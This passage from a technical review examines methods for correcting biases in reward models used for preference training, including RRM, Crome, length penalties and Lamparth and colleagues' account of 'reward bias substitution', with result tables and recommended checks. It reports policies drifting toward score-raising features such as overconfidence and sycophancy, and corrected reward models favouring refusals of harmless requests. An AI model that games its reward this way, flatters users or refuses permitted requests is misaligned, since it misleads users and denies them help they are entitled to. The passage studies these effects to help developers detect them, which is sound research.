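| Liu and colleagues: RRM | 84.2% | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% |
| Srivastava and colleagues: ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Srivastava and colleagues: RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
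| Srivastava and colleagues: Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

RRM lowered the reasoning score by four points in the original study but raised it slightly in the later one, while its effect on safety went from positive to negative. How much RRM lowers performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the training data. Crome did better than RRM on average, but in three of the six combinations of base model and reward model type that Srivastava and colleagues tested, it scored lower on the harder chat questions, by up to 3.3 points.

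RRM cut the average length of answers chosen by best-of-64 selection from 2,992 characters to 1,770. Policies trained by direct preference optimization also wrote shorter answers, and their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Their ordinary win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so most of the apparent gain depends on the adjustment for length.

In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning answers in the training data. An ordinary reward model learned to favour the phrase, and RRM was less affected. This is good evidence that the method can weaken a feature that nobody has specified, though a fixed opening phrase is much easier to isolate than tone.

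The ties contributed little to RRM. Without them, the length-controlled win rate was 51.7% and the answers were just as short. Most of the benefit must have come from comparisons in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one, similar to those Singhal and colleagues had used to reduce length bias. Ties mattered more for Crome, where every version with them did better than the version without. One reason may be that Crome's improved answers tend to be longer or more polished, and the ties counteract this.

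Some of Crome's advantage may also come from the language model that writes its examples. Crome beat RRM by 5.3 points on average when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them, but by 2.6 points when the weaker Gemma-3-27B did. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself works, but the drop suggests that the reward model also learned from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good.

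Crome still relies on surface features. Its accuracy fell by about 20% when the researchers paraphrased the test material or added irrelevant text and code, compared with about 22% for RRM. It beat the other reward models on 21 of the 23 kinds of change.

### What each method must know

The studies used different reward models and benchmarks, so their accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods. The methods also require different kinds of knowledge.

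| Method | What the developer must supply | Main cost found in tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A named feature, examples with and without it, and a suitable α | 0.8 points on RewardBench 2 | Whether the feature is deserved |
| Rubric | A list of criteria and a reliable grader | Worse instruction-following in two of three models | Anything the criteria leave out |
| RRM | Only existing comparisons | Four points on reasoning in one study | Features that depend on the prompt |
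| Crome | A language model that knows what matters | Up to 3.3 points on harder chat, compared with RRM | Qualities that language model overlooks or misjudges |

RRM needs the least information because it assumes that anything independent of the prompt is irrelevant. That assumption is wrong for some moral features. If one off-topic answer contains a racist insult and the other doesn't, RRM labels them a tie, though the insult is a reason to reject an answer to any question. RRM can also label an unsafe answer the winner, even if it lost its original comparison, when it is paired with an off-topic one. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering out such examples with a separate safety model, which would require someone to define what is unsafe.

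RRM has the opposite problem with sycophancy, because whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user said. Suppose an answer agrees with a user that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. When the same answer is placed under a question about burns, it no longer agrees with the user, so a tie there can't teach the reward model to ignore agreement. Crome could correct the false claim and label the corrected answer the winner, if its language model can supply the correct fact. The rubric's grader doesn't need the correct fact to detect that the user's opinion changed the answer, but it would give no sycophancy penalty to a model that would have repeated the myth whatever the user said.

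## When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can remove one bias from a reward model and still make the trained policy worse, because training then favours whatever else raises the score. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their main experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers, but the model also became more confident and got more trivia questions wrong.

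### A length penalty and its side effects

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model from Meta. The researchers trained it for 600 steps on general-purpose prompts, with Skywork-Llama 8B as the reward model. For each prompt, training compared four of the policy's answers with one another. The penalty subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. The researchers trained the policy with four random seeds at each setting, for twelve runs in total. They then tested each trained policy on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For each question, the policy wrote its own answer and stated the probability that it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers with the correct ones.

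| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 (no penalty) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

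The control runs used the same prompts, reward model and number of steps as the others, and differed only in having no penalty. They barely changed confidence, accuracy or calibration, so training against this reward model didn't cause the damage by itself. The steady MMLU scores also suggest that the policy hadn't become less capable in general, although choosing from listed answers is easier than producing one.

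Accuracy clearly fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The 95% interval at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 are too small to be sure of. The stronger penalty was also severe, since the 8 points it subtracted for 100 extra tokens correspond to odds of about 3,000 to one under the Bradley-Terry model. A weaker penalty might do little harm.

The stronger penalty increased overconfidence mainly by lowering accuracy, which the word "overconfidence" can obscure. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 with the stronger penalty. Of the 19 added points, 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

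Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so dropping it saves roughly 0.7 points at λ = 8, and reward models tend to score the direct version higher. This is plausible, but they didn't measure hedging in the answers or test whether the reward for confidence had grown. They also didn't count refusals, which they think are an unlikely explanation, partly because the grader used the correct answers as its standard. But a refusal would also fail to match the correct answer.

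The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues cite similar evidence from Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a fixed length penalty to three other models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal, which the penalty didn't target. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples and didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

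### How the features are linked

An invented example shows how removing a reward for length can raise confidence. Suppose the starting model's answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds the three, though only quality matters. Longer answers hedge more, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence. They also contain more useful facts, so length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

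If the features follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve), the formula for the optimal policy gives a simple result:

average of feature j after training = (1/β) × sum over k of (weight of feature k in the reward) × (correlation between j and k)

The sum includes j itself, which has a correlation of 1 with itself. The table sets β to 1.

| Feature | Average after training on the original reward | Average after removing length from the reward |
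|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 |
| Confidence | −0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Quality | 0.3 + 0 + 1 = 1.3 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |

The reward for length had limited how confident answers were, because longer answers hedged more. When that reward is removed, confidence doubles, even though the reward gives confidence the same weight as before. Quality falls because some of the lost length was useful content. A developer who inspected the corrected reward would see only that it no longer favored length.

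Lamparth and colleagues used the same kind of model in their theory. They also simulated a version with a curved reward for length, fitting it to 100,000 comparisons at a time. The results matched the prediction in all eight cases they tested.

Real answers show links of this sort. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so penalising length could favour endorsement. But when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the same posts, those verdicts had no reliable link with length. In the training experiment, the length penalty also had no clear effect on how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

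### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They compare the policies on true quality and on every unwanted feature except the one the correction targets.

| Outcome | True quality | Other unwanted features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
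| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | No change | No change |

A change counts only if it is larger than sampling error would explain. The length-penalty experiment counts as harmful substitution if TriviaQA accuracy is the measure of true quality. But MMLU accuracy didn't fall, and nobody judged whether the shorter answers to the general-purpose prompts were better or worse.

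The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it includes changes in either direction. In the researchers' worked example of harmful substitution, the reward model favours a second unwanted feature, and the correction makes that feature less common. Few people would describe this as swapping one bias for another. Some increases are also welcome. If a correction made a policy more accurate and its stated confidence rose to match, the rise would count as a side effect under the scheme, even though the higher confidence would be justified. Calibration is therefore a better measure to track than average confidence.

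The outcome can also depend on which answers a developer uses to estimate the correction. In one simulation, the researchers kept the reward model and the starting policy fixed and changed only the average length of those answers. This moved the result from success with side effects to harmful substitution. The reward for length was curved, so the estimate of its slope depended on how long the answers were.

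### Why a fixed set of answers isn't enough

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, as RewardBench does. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from such a set can always tell apart success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the set.

Their proof changes only the starting model and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same. Suppose again that the reward is length plus confidence plus quality, the correction removes length, and β is 1. Confidence and quality then each change by the negative of their correlation with length in the starting model's answers.

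| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof uses +0.5 where the table has −0.5 for confidence, so the second feature falls instead of rising. The argument is the same.)

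All four cases get identical scores on the fixed test because nothing in the test involves the starting model. Adding more questions or measuring more features of the same answers wouldn't change that.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that each conversation has a single turn. Scores and features must stay within limits, no feature can duplicate a combination of the others, and each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. It also requires test answers that don't come from the starting model. If the answers do come from that model and β is known, a developer can weight each answer in proportion to exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model rarely produces.

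The result concerns what fixed tests can guarantee, and such tests can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of error and optimised a policy against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with how well the policies performed of 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. This makes accuracy good evidence for a developer choosing between reward models, but models with similar accuracy still produced noticeably different policies.

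Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in scale, such as the one that occurred when Wu reversed some of the labels. A correction that halves every score has the same effect on training as doubling β, so a policy might appear less biased only because the correction weakened training as a whole.

The matching positive theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome by also examining what the two trained policies write. The outcomes are defined by changes in average quality and in the average level of each unwanted feature, so anyone who knows those averages for both policies can find the outcome in the table. The same proof covers policies trained by direct preference optimization, since it doesn't depend on how the policies were trained.

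This theorem, however, assumes that the developer can measure true quality, which preference labels don't reveal, and has a complete list of unwanted features. If nobody measures flattery, an increase in it will go unnoticed. Averages can also hide changes. A policy that became overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones could have the same average confidence as before.

### Re-testing two published corrections

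Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections, the curve subtraction from Huang and colleagues and the linear probe from Fein and colleagues. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each selected the best one, with and without each correction. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and a set of school mathematics problems.

Curve subtraction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all the AlpacaEval answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The length-adjusted win rates below compare the answers chosen after each correction with those chosen before it, so 50% means no improvement.

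| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | With the probe | With curve subtraction | Win rate, probe | Win rate, curve subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
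| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Curve subtraction turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On the mathematics problems, it did the opposite and left all five reward models with a preference for longer solutions. AllenAI-Llama's accuracy on these problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Differences between prompts probably explain both results. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive high scores, a curve of score against length fitted across all prompts will rise steeply, and subtracting it will penalise long answers too much within each prompt. In mathematics, hard problems tend to have long solutions and low scores, so the curve can slope downwards, and subtracting it then gives long solutions extra credit.

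The probe did better, weakening the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts for every reward model and improving the chosen answers for four of the five. For AllenAI-Llama, it made the chosen answers worse, even though it moved the correlation closer to zero. Without the probe, that model tended to score shorter answers higher, which may have been partly justified.

Most of these differences are small. The researchers also left curve subtraction at its standard strength, and Lamparth, Fein and their colleague Mykel Kochenderfer had all worked on the competing probe. The comparison is still useful, especially because it includes a failure of their own method. It doesn't show that either correction replaced one bias with another, since the researchers didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other unwanted feature in the chosen answers, and the losses could equally be overcorrection.

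### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough to certify success by their standard.

Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the methods, though for those from Huang and colleagues and from Fein and colleagues, the evidence came from the re-tests. At one setting, a third method, the length penalty for direct preference optimization by Park and colleagues (2024), cut the policy's win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Either way, the result came from single training runs.

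Twelve works reported better quality in the policy's own answers but didn't measure enough other features to show whether another bias had grown stronger. RRM, for example, tracked only length. Crome tracked length and refusals, and found that best-of-N selection with its reward model raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. None of the 30 works measured how confident the trained policy's answers sounded, although confidence is one of the features a length correction seems most likely to change.

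The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers, but one of them shows how a reward model's preferences can shift. To reduce bias, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) gave less weight to some training comparisons, including ones in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The reward model then tended to prefer short refusals to longer helpful answers, even when the request was harmless, and its accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 percentage points.

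The survey doesn't show that the other methods failed, because even a perfect correction couldn't be certified if its developers hadn't measured confidence. The twelve works that found better quality have evidence in their favour, and a large improvement may justify side effects. Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests leave out the same measurements, so they couldn't certify a success either.

### Testing the policy's own answers

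The researchers recommend checks that a developer can run before claiming that a correction works.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Use the reward model, with and without the correction, for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and compare the quality of the answers | Harm that a fixed test misses |
| Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in both sets of answers | Substitution and side effects |
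| Measure the link between score and the targeted feature within each prompt | A bias that disappears only when prompts are pooled |
| Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after | Changes in the policy caused by scale |
| Repeat the test with starting models from at least two families | Results that depend on the starting model |
| Estimate the correction separately from human-labelled and AI-labelled answers | Results that depend on who supplied the labels |
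| If quality doesn't improve, try the correction at partial strength | Whether the full correction went too far |

The last check helps a developer decide what to do next. If removing half of the reward for length improves quality but removing all of it doesn't, the correction was too strong. In the example with length, confidence and quality, removing half would lower quality by 0.15 instead of 0.3, so any partial correction is worse than none. The developer would then need to find what useful content the longer answers contained and reward that directly.

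Most of these checks take little compute, since best-of-N selection needs no training. Measuring quality is harder, because an AI judge that uses the same criteria as the reward model will tend to score the same mistakes highly. Unlike trivia or mathematics questions, a request for advice from someone whose mother has died has no answer key, so before testing a correction on such requests, a developer would have to decide whether a warmer reply is a side effect or an improvement.

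If the new policy passes every check, the developer can conclude only that the correction didn't shift the policy towards any of the features they measured. A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy could miss an increase in refusals, as in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. Reading a sample of the new policy's answers would help the developer find other features to measure.
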